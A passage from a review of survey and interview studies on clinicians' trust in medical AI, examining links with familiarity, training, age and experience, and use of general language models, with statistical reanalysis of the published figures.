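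People who know little about AI are often hopeful about it. This combination is common enough in Italy that *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap*, which covers 35 studies of patients, professionals and students, takes its title from it.

### Three explanations for the same link

Even where familiarity and trust are correlated, as in China and Turkey, a one-time survey cannot show why. Using AI may build trust, trust may lead people to use AI, or something else, such as a general interest in technology, may lead to both. These explanations call for different policies. For example, a hospital that runs courses to raise trust is wasting its money if only people who already trust AI attend.

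The technology acceptance model, a standard account of why people take up new technology, supports the idea that trust comes first. In this model, which Kritz used as the basis for the Austrian questionnaire, people who expect a tool to be useful and easy to use form a favourable attitude, then an intention to use it, and then use it. Attitude also comes before training when courses are optional. The 28% of Turkish radiologists with formal training got it from hospital courses, congresses or private providers, and people who think AI is worthless rarely sign up for such training. Disappointed users may also stop using AI, which leaves mostly satisfied people in a survey of current users.

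This explanation is weaker for tools that an employer buys. In Austria, 17 of the 21 non-users who answered the question said that AI was not available at their workplace, so their opinion of it can hardly have stopped them from using it. Personal enthusiasm probably explains who studies AI better than it explains who has a tool such as a nodule detector at work.

That leaves the influence of other factors. A clear example comes from Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They had 259 clinicians, nearly all of them in general hospital medicine, choose treatments for patients with breathing failure, partly with AI advice. Afterwards they asked whether the participants had used a decision-support tool in their clinical work before. The 78 who had and the 181 who had not turned out to be different kinds of people:

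| | Had used such a tool | Had not |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 38 | 34 |
| Men | 59% | 38% |
| Physicians (the rest were nurse practitioners and physician assistants) | 83% | 69% |
| Median years in practice | 7 | 4 |

All of these differences except the last were statistically significant. They matter because the two groups also behaved differently. When the software withheld advice that was probably wrong, clinicians new to AI failed to give needed treatment 13 percentage points more often than they had without any AI. Among clinicians experienced with AI, the increase was 2 points. Experience with the software may explain this gap, but Jabbour and colleagues point out that age, gender or medical training could also explain it.

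As a hypothetical illustration, if 70% of men and 50% of women trusted AI and using it changed nobody's mind, the gender mix above would mean that about 62% of the experienced group and 58% of the inexperienced group trusted it. This 4-point gap, caused by gender alone, is too small to account for a correlation like the Turkish one, but several such factors could add up.

Among radiologists in the 2019 international survey, men had about twice the odds of reporting advanced knowledge of AI (odds ratio 2.10) and higher odds of a positive attitude (1.77). People who worked in academic hospitals or used social media professionally also reported more knowledge. These factors and age do not fully account for the link between knowledge and attitude, which remained after the researchers adjusted for them.

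However, none of these surveys measured respondents' general curiosity about technology, so researchers could not adjust for it. There is a hint in the Chinese survey that this curiosity matters. Having heard of AI was associated with a higher opinion of its usefulness (odds ratio 2.10), and this association was stronger than the one for having used AI at work. Having heard of AI doesn't require hands-on experience, but it may be a sign that someone pays attention to the subject.

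The workplace may play the same role. Residents who felt well supported by their training programme were more willing to use AI (1.22), and those with symptoms of burnout were less willing (0.71). In Austria, physicians whose colleagues considered AI important had more positive attitudes themselves. A well-funded department with happy staff may buy good software and train people to use it, and its staff may find the software easier to like.

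### What happened when tools arrived

Surveying the same people before and after a tool arrives gives stronger evidence, because fixed traits such as gender can't explain a change in their answers. Other changes in the same months still could, such as a software update or new staffing. The best test would introduce a tool in some departments before others, in random order, and survey the same clinicians each time. The available studies use weaker designs.

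The most detailed study followed a radiology department at a large public hospital in Brisbane. For *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) conducted 43 interviews over three periods: the year before the department introduced software that marks findings on chest CT scans, the eight weeks of the rollout, and the year after it. Beforehand, staff were curious and willing. Trust fell during the rollout because the software was inconsistent and raised many false alarms. One registrar called it "Not very accurate. Just a splatter approach". Over the following year, some radiologists came to use it as a second check, and others ignored it.

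Naicker and colleagues also counted the obstacles and helpful factors that came up in interviews. The raw totals are misleading because the number of interviews varied. Per interview, there were about 3.5 obstacles before the rollout, 6.1 during it and 4.6 afterwards. Helpful factors rose from 1.1 to 1.6 and then 1.8. Use seems to have made people better informed about both. But only nine people were interviewed more than once, so part of the change could come from talking to different staff.

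*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* reports that clinicians at Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic network, came to trust a language-model tool that advises them on patients. They began with scepticism and some fear that the tool would replace them, but their trust grew over time. Among the studies of real deployments, this is the best support for the view. However, familiarity was not the only thing that changed, as the clinicians also had repeated training and help from colleagues, and the developers made the tool easier to use.

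Radiographers lost trust even faster than the Brisbane radiologists. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers X-rays of arms and hands, followed by the AI's diagnosis and a map of the areas it had relied on. The researchers knew that the software was poor on these images. It was right on 12 of the 21 examinations (57%), and each participant saw three of the 21. Self-reported trust fell during the experiment. Trust ratings rose in the breast-image experiment with 28 clinicians, where the tool was 81% accurate, but the wording of the question also changed.

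Together these results suggest that clinicians who use a tool come to trust it more if it works well and less if it works badly. The evidence is thin, but this pattern would explain why surveys comparing users with non-users so often find little difference in trust, since they mix people whose tool impressed them with people whose tool did not.

### What happened after courses

Training reliably raises self-rated knowledge. In *A framework to integrate artificial intelligence training into radiology residency programs*, 12 participants rated their confidence in their knowledge at 3.25 before a three-day course and 6.5 after it. They gave both ratings after the course, so they may have rated their earlier knowledge too low and exaggerated the gain. *AI-RADS*, a curriculum for radiology residents, also improved how well they felt they understood AI research papers, but neither result is about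 trust.

When researchers did ask about trust or optimism, the results were mixed. In *AI for Doctors*, Hedderich, Keicher and colleagues (2021) ran a 12-week online course on AI in medical imaging for doctors, students and researchers in Munich. Participants felt more skilled afterwards in every area on the questionnaire, but their median agreement that AI would benefit patients in the foreseeable future fell from 5 out of 5 to 4 (p = 0.020). This is limited evidence because 28 of the 93 people who enrolled finished the course, and those who signed up were so optimistic at the start that their answers had little room to rise.

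A shorter and more recent course points the same way. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a 30-minute workshop that taught critical appraisal of AI output to residents in internal medicine between July and December 2025. The residents used AI tools, compared the results with one another and then assessed the recommendations. Before the workshop, 53 of them answered a questionnaire, and 44 did so afterwards:

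| Share who agreed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Confident in critically appraising AI output | 60% | 80% |
| Concerned about inaccurate predictions | 70% | 89% |
| Trust AI-based clinical tools | 60% | 66% |

The share of residents who expressed trust rose from 32 of 53 (60%) before to 29 of 44 (66%) after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Concern about errors rose about three times as much.

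The responses of general practitioners and internists in *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* (2026) fit the view better. After a course and a period of using AI, more of them believed it was right over 80% of the time in diagnosis and treatment planning, and more felt willing to use it in practice and confident about doing so. The second questionnaire came after both the course and the hands-on use, so it is unclear which made the difference.

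What a course teaches probably matters more than whether doctors took one. Doctors who practise finding a system's errors should become more worried about errors, while those who practise working with it may become more impressed. The link between training and confidence at MD Anderson could reflect either kind of course. The residents' workshop barely changed their stated trust, but they felt better able to tell good advice from bad afterwards. A hospital that judged the workshop by stated trust alone would miss that benefit.

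## The view that trust falls with years of practice

Another common view is that trust in clinical AI falls as clinicians get older and more experienced. This is plausible, since a doctor who finished training in 2024 may have revised for exams with a chatbot, while a consultant with 25 years' experience learned to read scans without AI and has seen other promising technologies disappoint. At MD Anderson, respondents aged 60 and over seemed to use AI less than younger colleagues. If the view is right, hospitals should aim their training at senior staff, as several of the research teams below recommend.

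### Evidence that younger clinicians trust AI more

Li and colleagues surveyed 228 Chinese oncologists in 2023, and 52% said they trusted health AI. In the youngest group, aged around 30, 25 of 28 said so (89%, p = 0.004). Because the group was small, the confidence interval is wide, from about 73% to 96%, but even its lower end is well above the 47% among the other 200 oncologists.

The share of oncologists who considered AI beneficial seems to drop after the youngest age group and then stay nearly level, rather than fall steadily with age. All 28 of the youngest oncologists agreed that AI is beneficial. The published totals imply that about 71% of those aged 31 to 50 agreed, as did 68% of those aged 51 to 60.

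Answers about benefit did not differ significantly by years of practice, but Li and colleagues report that trust differed by age and education. Among those with a master's degree, 59% trusted AI, compared with 49% of those with a doctorate and 39% of those with a bachelor's degree. The study tested one trait at a time, so if younger oncologists more often hold a master's degree, education could explain part of the age gap, or age part of the education gap.

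Junior and senior clinicians also differ when they judge the same AI output. In *Exploring the Role of AI in Managing Treatment Recommendations for Lymphedema*, Fabi, Egli and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT write treatment advice for six fictional patients with lymphoedema, a swelling of the arm or leg that often follows cancer surgery or radiotherapy. Between January and March 2025, 67 clinicians in 11 countries rated the advice on a scale from 1 to 9. They included board-certified doctors, who had completed their specialist training, and residents, who had not.

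| Average rating | Residents (33) | Board-certified doctors (24) | Physiotherapists and specialist nurses (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in ChatGPT's answers | 6.5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Willingness to use it in clinical work | 6.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Would recommend it for clinical decisions | 7.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Diagnostic accuracy of the advice | 7.7 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| Indication of sources | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
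| Communication of uncertainty | 3.7 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

The residents were 28 years old on average and the board-certified doctors 45. Their trust ratings differed by 1.1 points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 2.0). But the residents had never managed lymphoedema, while the board-certified doctors specialised in it, so the study compared novices with experts as much as younger doctors with older ones. Several experts commented that the advice neglected surgery, such as joining lymph vessels to veins, which a resident who has never seen such an operation is unlikely to notice. ChatGPT had mentioned these operations in four of the six cases, but only briefly and as a fallback.

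The residents still gave ChatGPT the lowest marks of any group for sources, which it had not cited at all, and for admitting uncertainty. Fabi and colleagues also recruited the groups differently. They invited 64 specialists by name, of whom 24 replied, but reached residents through mass e-mails and a student network. Residents who were already keen on ChatGPT may have been the most likely to answer.

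In the largest and most recent of these surveys, *Prepared or Unprepared?*, Rabiu, Zubair and colleagues (2026) surveyed 761 Nigerian health workers between December 2025 and March 2026. About a third were physicians, and the rest included nurses, radiographers, laboratory scientists, pharmacists and administrators. On a five-point scale of attitudes to AI, people with under 10 years of experience averaged 3.82 and those with over 20 years averaged 3.34. Individual scores varied a lot (a standard deviation of 0.84), so a randomly chosen person from the less experienced group would have a more positive attitude than one from the more experienced group only about two times in three.

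The p-value for this gap (below 0.001) is hard to check because the calculation appears to count all 761 respondents, including those with 10 to 20 years of experience, who belong to neither group. Still, a gap of this size in a survey this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear how much of the gap reflects trust, because the score also covers AI's usefulness, willingness to train and fear of losing one's job. That fear rose from 2.89 among people with one to five years of experience to 3.67 among those with over 20. If the four topics had equal weight, fear alone would account for about 0.2 of the 0.48-point drop. People who feared for their jobs trusted AI less, but the correlation was moderate (−0.34). Scores differed about as much by profession as by experience, averaging 3.78 for physicians and 3.21 for administrative staff.

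### What emergency radiologists think of their juniors

Centini, Fedorov and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2025) also appear to support this view in *Radiologists’ perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in emergency radiology*. Between October 2024 and August 2025, they e-mailed about 5,000 authors of recent radiology papers around the world and received 57 answers. They report in the abstract that trust in AI varied by experience, "with less experienced radiologists viewed as more trusting".

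The questionnaire asked respondents which radiologists they believed trusted AI more. Of the 57, 31 (54%) chose less experienced radiologists, 12 (21%) chose more experienced ones, and 14 (25%) saw no difference. These are opinions about colleagues, so the survey could have produced the same 54% even if all radiologists trusted AI equally, as long as most respondents assumed that younger people are keener on technology. About 45 of the 57 had more than 10 years of experience, so the result mostly reflects senior radiologists' views of junior ones.

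Senior radiologists' opinion has some value because they check residents' reports and see how residents use software. But they may be more likely to notice when a resident accepts a false alarm than when a consultant does.

Centini and colleagues did ask respondents about their own attitude. About 13% felt very comfortable relying on AI for a diagnosis, 39% somewhat comfortable and 33% uncomfortable. Comparing these answers by years of experience would have tested the claim directly, but the published results omit this comparison. It would have been very imprecise anyway, because the least experienced group had about 12 respondents. The discussion section nonetheless describes a "generational divide", which the data can't establish.

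*Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* reports interviews from Northern Ireland that have the same limitation. Some interviewees described older clinicians as reluctant to adopt AI and younger staff as more comfortable with it.

### Surveys with no decline, or a different pattern

*An integrative review on the acceptance of artificial intelligence among healthcare professionals* (Lambert, Madi and colleagues, 2023) reached no firm conclusion about age, according to the same Northern Irish study. Two of the studies it covered suggested that younger people may trust AI more readily, while others found no link between age and willingness to work with it. Newer surveys are also inconsistent.

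Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, surveyed staff at two Danish emergency departments in June and July 2025 who used software that draws a red box around suspected fractures on X-rays. At most 86 people could have answered, and 56 did, including doctors, nurses, and medical and chiropractic students. Thirty-eight agreed that they trusted the tool to detect fractures correctly. Twenty-one had more than 10 years' experience assessing X-rays.

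Jul and colleagues take this as a sign that even very experienced staff may trust the tool, but the results do not show how many of them did. Eighteen people did not say they trusted it, so the number who did among the 21 most experienced could be anywhere from three to 21. If the eight people who gave a qualified answer, such as that the tool must fit the clinical examination, are counted as trusting it, the minimum rises to 11. Jul and colleagues write that they could not determine whether experience influenced trust. The study is therefore weak evidence against the view, though it does show that trust in a tool can be common in a workplace with many very experienced staff.

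A German survey of 169 physicians who refer patients for scans gives slightly better evidence of no effect (Gotta, Grünewald and colleagues, 2025, *Implementation of AI in radiology*). The general practitioners had practised for 19 years on average, the surgeons for 11.5 and the internists for 7, but their ratings of AI in radiology did not differ significantly (p = 0.12). If years of practice strongly reduced enthusiasm, the general practitioners should have been clearly less positive. However, Gotta and colleagues did not test experience directly, and the groups do different work, which could hide an effect.

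Among the 65 remote radiologists in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, brain-imaging specialists were about as likely as the others to trust the software when it agreed with them (11 of 23 specialists and 22 of 42 others). But more of the specialists thought that checking its false alarms took more time than the tool was worth (52%, compared with 24% of the others; p = 0.03). The researchers did not ask about years of practice, so the specialists were not necessarily more experienced.

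In other surveys, attitudes improve with years of practice and then decline. In *Exploring Medical Doctors’ Confidence in Artificial Intelligence*, doctors rated AI's effect on patients' outcomes. Those with 11 to 20 years of experience gave the highest average rating (4.3), and those with 21 or more gave 3.8. The average rating fell with age, from 4.2 among doctors aged 25 to 34 to 3.5 among those aged 55 and over. Taken alone, the age figures would support the view that trust falls with years of practice, while the figures for the first 20 years of practice might contradict it.

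*Perception and Knowledge of Hospital Workers Toward Using Artificial Intelligence* shows an even less regular pattern. Among workers with less than 5 years of experience, 87% believed AI would improve healthcare, compared with 60% of those with 5 to 10 years. But workers with 10 to 20 years were more positive than those with 5 to 10 about whether AI improves patients' outcomes (46% against 27%). Half of those with over 20 years were not at all comfortable using AI, though the confidence interval (30% to 70%) implies that this group had only about 20 people.

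At least one small result goes in the opposite direction. *R-AI-diographers*, a study of UK radiographers, found that those over 35 were more likely than younger ones to expect AI to leave more time for patients. That is optimism about working conditions, and it is only weak evidence of whether the older radiographers trusted the software's findings.

### Age, generation and career stage

Some of this disagreement arises because "younger" and "less experienced" are different things. Years in practice are counted from qualification, so a nurse who becomes a doctor at 40 is older than most colleagues with the same experience. Seniority is a rank, which a doctor may reach early or never. Age, experience and seniority usually rise together, as the first two did in the breast-image experiment, so they are hard to separate.

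Generation, meaning when someone was born and trained, is harder still to separate from age:

$$\text{age} = \text{year of survey} - \text{year of birth}$$

In a survey carried out once, the year is the same for everyone, so knowing a person's age means knowing their birth year. No statistical adjustment can tell whether a 55-year-old distrusts AI because of being 55 or because of having trained in the 1990s. The explanations do lead to different forecasts, if the tools themselves stay the same:

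| Explanation | Why juniors would trust AI more | Today's residents in 20 years | Average trust in the profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | People grow warier of new technology as they get older | Less trusting than now | Roughly stable |
| Generation | They grew up and trained with similar technology | As trusting as now | Rises as older doctors retire |
| Career stage | They have less skill of their own to rely on | Less trusting, because they will be experts | Roughly stable |

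Testing these forecasts would mean surveying the same doctors over many years, or at least repeating the same questions and grouping the answers by birth year. None of the surveys above does this, but one study of 3,666 Chinese radiology residents by Chen and colleagues offers a hint. Age was one of the predictors of accepting AI, according to the summary in *Acceptance and Readiness for AI Among United Arab Emirates–Based Health Care Practitioners*. All of the residents were still in training, so differences in career stage can hardly explain the link.

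The other hint comes from people with no medical career. *Generative AI use before medical visits* covers members of the Polish public reached through social media. Among the 880 who had used AI for health questions, average trust in it was 4.21 out of 5 at ages 25 to 34 and 1.76 at 65 and over. Age or generation can therefore produce a steep decline in trust without any effect of medical experience. Trust declines much less among doctors, perhaps because all doctors have a long scientific education and many encounter AI at work.

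Young doctors also haven't necessarily learned about AI during their training. The American Medical Association found that whether physicians had received any AI training depended more on where they worked than on their age. *Awareness, trust, and expectations of AI for glaucoma care among Bulgarian ophthalmologists* found that eye doctors with 5 to 10 years of practice were more aware of AI than those with less than 5. Awareness was lower after 20 years, but the difference was not significant once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

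### What juniors and seniors know

The kind of AI a survey asks about probably matters too. Senior clinicians may know a particular tool better because they have worked with it in the same department for years, whereas juniors may know chatbots better. When Fabi and colleagues asked about ChatGPT, residents were the more trusting group, and several commented that they already used it to orient themselves in unfamiliar conditions. Jul and colleagues asked about a fracture detector that 39 of the 56 staff used at least weekly, and trust was high in a group with many veterans. Both results fit the idea, but the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

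A junior's trust may also reflect doubt about their own reading. Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a lump is malignant, and is right 81% of the time, the accuracy of the tool in the breast-image experiment. If a reader and the tool disagree, exactly one of them is right. When their mistakes are unrelated, the probability that the tool is the one that is right is

$$P = \frac{a(1-r)}{a(1-r) + r(1-a)}$$

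where $a$ is the tool's accuracy and $r$ is the reader's. For a resident who is right 70% of the time, this comes to 65%, so the resident should usually side with the tool. For an expert who is right 95% of the time, it is 18%, and the expert should usually overrule it. In practice, hard cases mislead both people and software, which makes the exact figures less reliable, but the direction holds.

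The resident and the expert could therefore agree that the tool is right 81% of the time and still answer a question about trust differently. Few surveys ask respondents to rate their own skill, so high reported trust could reflect either a high opinion of the software or a low opinion of that skill. Deferring to a tool is also not always wise, and the Northern Irish study cites research linking inexperience to automation bias.

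Seniority changes working conditions as well as skill. Jul and colleagues suggest that the most experienced staff may rely on the tool more because they have fewer colleagues to consult. They also suggest that these staff may rely on it less, because the AI result took about eight minutes to appear and experienced staff tend to open an X-ray as soon as it is taken. Either could be true, and the survey did not record who had used the tool in which case.

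### Worry about losing skills

In the American Medical Association's survey, 35% of early-career physicians were concerned about losing their own skills, compared with 21% of late-career physicians. If younger doctors were simply more comfortable with AI, this difference should run the other way. Among all physicians, 28% were concerned about their own skills, 40% about their colleagues' and 70% about those of medical students and residents.

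This doesn't contradict the finding that juniors trust AI more, because a doctor can trust a tool and still worry about its effect on their skills. The two may even go together. Doctors don't lose the ability to read X-rays by using software they constantly overrule, so those who fear losing skills probably expect the software to be good enough to rely on. Juniors also have more at stake, since they are still acquiring those skills and will need them for decades. In the same survey, 40% of physicians were equally excited and concerned about AI, though the association did not break this figure down by career stage.

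*Contouring in transition* reports a 2025 survey of 163 radiation oncologists and medical physicists in German-speaking countries. About two thirds routinely used AI outlining software, and 92% of these users found it helpful. But nearly half of all respondents feared that it would weaken residents' understanding of anatomy, which residents traditionally learn partly by drawing the outlines themselves.

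In Nigeria, the fear of being replaced was strongest among clinicians with the most years of practice, whereas in the United States the fear of losing skills was strongest among those with the fewest. The countries and professions differ, but either junior or senior clinicians could appear more sceptical depending on which concern a survey lists.

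## Whether everyday use of general language models goes with trust in clinical AI

Many clinicians now first use AI through general language models such as ChatGPT, not hospital software. Some expect daily use of these models to make people comfortable with AI in general, including clinical tools. An oncologist who regularly has a chatbot shorten letters, for example, gets used to asking software for a draft, finds that the draft is usually good, and learns to correct it when it isn't. Software that suggests a treatment may then seem familiar. If this view is right, trust in clinical tools should rise as chatbots spread, even in hospitals that offer no training.

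The opposite prediction is also reasonable. Frequent users see more of a language model's mistakes, including convincing but invented facts and references. They may also judge the two kinds of tool separately, because one program's ability to write good letters is no evidence that different software can find a tumour. An oncologist could use ChatGPT daily and still distrust a purpose-built clinical tool.

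No survey of practising oncologists or radiologists appears to have compared how far frequent users of language models and other clinicians trust a particular clinical AI tool. The closest surveys, from Luxembourg, China and Türkiye, compare groups of users on their support for AI or their opinion of the language model itself. The clearest estimate of a link comes from medical students.

### An estimate from medical students

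*A Pilot Study of Medical Student Opinions on Large Language Models* (Xu, Piranio and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey e-mailed in January 2024 to all 662 medical students at the University of Florida, of whom 102 completed it. The odds of trusting AI to assist in clinical decisions were 4.31 times as high among students who had used a language-model chatbot as among those who had not (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 15.71, p = 0.019).

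The paper describes users as 4.31 times "more likely" to trust AI, which overstates the gap, since 4.31 is a ratio of odds. The published totals fit this odds ratio only if the answers were split as follows:

| | Trusted AI | Neutral or did not trust it | Share who trusted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had used a chatbot (79) | 31 | 48 | 39% |
| Had not (23) | 3 | 20 | 13% |

The share who trusted AI was about three times as high among language model users as among non-users. This large difference depends heavily on the three non-users who trusted AI. With four, the odds ratio would have been 3.07 and the p-value 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

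Xu and colleagues did not adjust the estimate for other differences between users and non-users. Students who had come across AI in their courses, other activities or research had 4.30 times the odds of having used a chatbot and 2.70 times the odds of trusting AI, so some of the link between chatbot use and trust may come from this wider exposure. Third- and fourth-year students, who work with patients, also seemed less likely than first- and second-years to have used a chatbot (odds ratio 0.40) and to trust AI (0.41). Neither result is statistically significant, but if both differences are real, the stage of training explains another part of the link.

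Students counted as users if they had ever used a chatbot, so the estimate doesn't compare daily users with occasional ones. The trust question was about AI in general, but students who had just answered questions about ChatGPT may well have been thinking of ChatGPT. If so, the result would show only that people who use a chatbot think better of chatbots. When students predicted how much they would trust AI in five years, the link with chatbot use was weaker and no longer significant (odds ratio 2.50, interval 0.97 to 6.45).

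People can also develop a positive attitude to AI without using chatbots. *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT*, a national follow-up by the same group, describes a 2023 survey of medical graduates in the United Arab Emirates. Most had not used ChatGPT during medical school, but those with earlier experience of AI were much more positive about its role in patient care.

### Oncologists in Luxembourg

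The oncology survey that comes closest to testing whether everyday use goes with trust is from Luxembourg. Between January and February 2026, Kaddu-Mulindwa and colleagues invited all 42 oncologists and oncology trainees in the country, and 25 answered. All 25 had used language models, so there were no non-users to compare them with. The researchers instead compared the five who reported using AI for clinical decision support with the other 20, of whom 13 used it at work for other tasks and seven only privately.

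| | Confident in AI as a support tool | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical users | 5 of 5 | 100% | 56.5% to 100% |
| Everyone else | 16 of 20 | 80% | 58.4% to 91.9% |

The gap between 100% and 80% is weak evidence that use and trust go together, because the intervals overlap almost entirely. The 100% comes from only five people, so the true share of such oncologists who are confident could be below 60%.

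Fisher's exact test, a method suited to small groups, shows how easily chance could produce this gap. Four of the 25 respondents did not express confidence. If those four were scattered at random among the 25, the probability that none of them would fall among the five clinical users is

$$\frac{\binom{20}{4}}{\binom{25}{4}} = \frac{4{,}845}{12{,}650} \approx 0.38$$

The full test also counts every other split that is no more likely than this one, such as two of the four being clinical users. The resulting p-value is about 0.55, far above the 0.05 threshold.

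The survey could hardly have produced a significant result. All five clinical users were confident, so the p-value would have dropped below 0.05 only if at most nine of the other 20 (45%) had been confident, and 16 (80%) were.

The number of oncologists needed for a fair test depends on the size of the difference. Suppose that 80% of ordinary users and 95% of clinical users are confident, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 0.05 level. The number needed in each group is

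$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ is 0.80, $p_2$ is 0.95 and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.875. The top of the fraction comes to about 1.69 and the bottom to 0.0225, so each group needs about 75 people. The total of 150 is more than three times the number of oncologists in Luxembourg. Only a survey across several countries, or in a much larger one, could settle the question.

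A larger sample would not fix the problem with the measure used to compare the two groups. "Confidence" here appears to be the same answer that the researchers elsewhere report as support for AI as a decision-support tool, since the 5 and 16 confident respondents in the two groups add up to the 21 supporters. An oncologist can support such tools in principle but distrust the ones available, as several respondents seem to have done. Also, most of the clinical use was only for documentation.

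Age could also distort the comparison. Of the 19 respondents under 46, 15 used AI professionally, compared with 3 of the 6 older ones. Kaddu-Mulindwa and colleagues ran no significance tests and describe these comparisons as useful only for generating hypotheses.

### Radiologists in China

The largest comparison of users and non-users, a survey of radiologists, found almost no difference between them. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes of radiologists and interns toward the adoption of GPT-like technologies*, analysed answers from 1,289 radiologists and radiology interns at 197 Chinese hospitals, collected between October 2023 and May 2024. Only 125 (9.7%) had used ChatGPT or a similar system. The researchers asked whether respondents, leaving policies and costs aside, would be willing to try or keep using such systems.

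| | Willing | Not willing | Share willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had used a GPT-like system (125) | 119 | 6 | 95.2% |
| Had not (1,164) | 1,104 | 60 | 94.8% |

The p-value is 0.86, and the odds ratio works out to about 1.08, with an interval from roughly 0.46 to 2.55, so a strong link like the one among the Florida students is unlikely here, though a moderate one in either direction remains possible. Willing and unwilling respondents also gave similar ratings of how well they understood GPT-like systems (p = 0.29) and AI in general (p = 0.27).

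Nearly everyone said yes, which left little room for language model users to be more supportive than non-users. The yes-or-no question probably exaggerated support. Of the 352 respondents who chose the neutral midpoint on a five-point version, 307 counted as supporters on the yes-or-no version. Comparing users with non-users on the five-point scale would have been a better test, but Xia and colleagues did not publish that comparison.

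Willingness was linked much more clearly to some opinions than to personal use. Respondents were more willing if they thought GPT-like systems would improve decision support (odds ratio 2.67), favoured government regulation (2.25), or gave more weight to colleagues' use of these systems (1.77). Radiologists with longer careers were also slightly more willing, with the odds rising by about 3% per year of work before adjustment for other factors.

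The Chinese survey counted anyone with any experience of language models as a user, and it took place when few radiologists had any, which limits what it shows about everyday use. More importantly, being willing to use a language model is different from trusting a program that reads scans. The survey is good evidence that radiologists could be enthusiastic about language models without having used them, but much weaker evidence about whether use changes their opinion of clinical tools.

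### Trust in the language model itself

Surveys in gynaecological oncology, which treats cancers such as those of the ovary, cervix and womb, asked directly about trust in language models. *Current practices and perceptions of ChatGPT in gynecologic oncology* (Yalçın, Taşkın and colleagues, 2026) reports 111 responses collected between July and September 2025, 100 of them from Türkiye. Two-thirds of respondents (74) used ChatGPT professionally. Users were more likely than non-users to agree that ChatGPT was reliable in gynaecological oncology and useful for preparing tumour boards, the meetings where specialists agree on a patient's treatment (p < 0.001 for both).

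Use and trust are clearly linked here, but both concern ChatGPT, so the finding doesn't show that trust in ChatGPT carries over to clinical AI tools. Trust could easily be what leads to use, since doctors who consider ChatGPT unreliable have good reason not to use it. A general interest in technology could also explain both, as it could for the link between familiarity and trust.

Two-thirds of respondents used ChatGPT, but 36% considered its content reliable, while 48% were neutral and 11% considered it unreliable. Only 19 of the 111 had used it to prepare for a tumour board or a clinical decision. The survey spread through social media and personal contacts, which probably attracted people already interested in ChatGPT, so trust among gynaecological oncologists in general may be lower.

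Of the 29 Hannover physicians whom Stalp and colleagues questioned, 20 used AI tools at least once a week, yet the group's median trust in treatment recommendations from a language model was only 4 out of 7. They rated the usefulness of these recommendations higher, with a median of 6, for example for improving the quality of their decisions, and gave a 5 for reliability in standard situations. They also expected more help with routine cases (6) than with complex ones (5).

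Stalp and colleagues also tested whether "AI literacy" predicted the intention to use such a system regularly. The literacy score included practical experience with language models in clinical settings, so this is one of the few tests in oncology that bear on the question. Each additional point of literacy went with a 0.08-point lower intention to use the system (interval from 0.55 points lower to 0.39 points higher). The result shows no sign of a link but doesn't rule out a modest one.

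The sample was too small for the model, which had 11 predictors for 29 people. Researchers usually want about ten people per predictor, or 110 here. The model predicted intended use rather than trust, and one of its predictors was also a score for intention to use. This overlap may have hidden the effects of the other predictors. Only seven of the 29 physicians specialised in gynaecological oncology.

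### Do heavy users see more errors?

The counter-view is that frequent users encounter more errors and keep different uses of AI separate. The survey by Yalçın and colleagues offers some support for the claim about errors. Of the 93 respondents who had used ChatGPT, 59 (63%) had come across inaccurate or misleading medical content. Among those with less than five years of experience, 42% used it daily, compared with 21% of their more experienced colleagues.

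Among ChatGPT users, the less experienced group was also more likely to have seen misleading content (29 of 38, or 76%) than the more experienced group (30 of 55, or 55%). Yalçın and colleagues report a p-value of 0.056, but their calculation includes people who never used ChatGPT and so could not have seen its errors. Without them, the p-value is about 0.03. More experienced doctors should be better at spotting a wrong statement about cancer treatment, so the difference probably reflects how often people used the tool more than how well they could judge it. The researchers did not compare daily users with occasional ones directly, so this explanation is an inference from the two experience groups.

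People can still trust AI tools after seeing them make errors. Kim, Jeong and colleagues surveyed 75 professionals in late 2024 for *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025). Of these, 23 were physicians and most of the others were researchers or data analysts. Forty used AI tools daily, and 37 had encountered hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Thirty reported high trust in the tools, 25 moderate trust and 12 low trust, so at least ten of the daily users did not report high trust.

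Of the 60 respondents who described how they dealt with hallucinations, 51 checked the output against other sources and 11 had stopped using the tool. People who use these tools regularly may therefore learn to check the output as much as to trust it. The Florida students partly fit this idea, since those with some understanding of AI had 5.06 times the odds of frequently checking a chatbot's answers (interval 1.17 to 21.84).

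### Different trust for different tasks

There is stronger evidence that clinicians distinguish between different uses of AI. Konnerth, Altay-Langguth and colleagues (2025), in *CHAT-RT study*, surveyed members of the German Society of Radiation Oncology in Germany, Austria and Switzerland about ChatGPT. Of the 1,213 members, 159 completed the questionnaire, and 87 of those were radiation oncologists. The methods section dates the survey to spring 2025 but the abstract dates it to spring 2024, so the year of the responses is uncertain.

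About a third of respondents (32%) never used ChatGPT, and 13% used it at least once a day. Users were much happier with it for some tasks than for others:

| Task | Used ChatGPT for it | Satisfied with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative work, such as e-mails | 56 (35%) | 53 of 56 (95%) |
| Scientific manuscripts | 48 (30%) | 44 of 48 (92%) |
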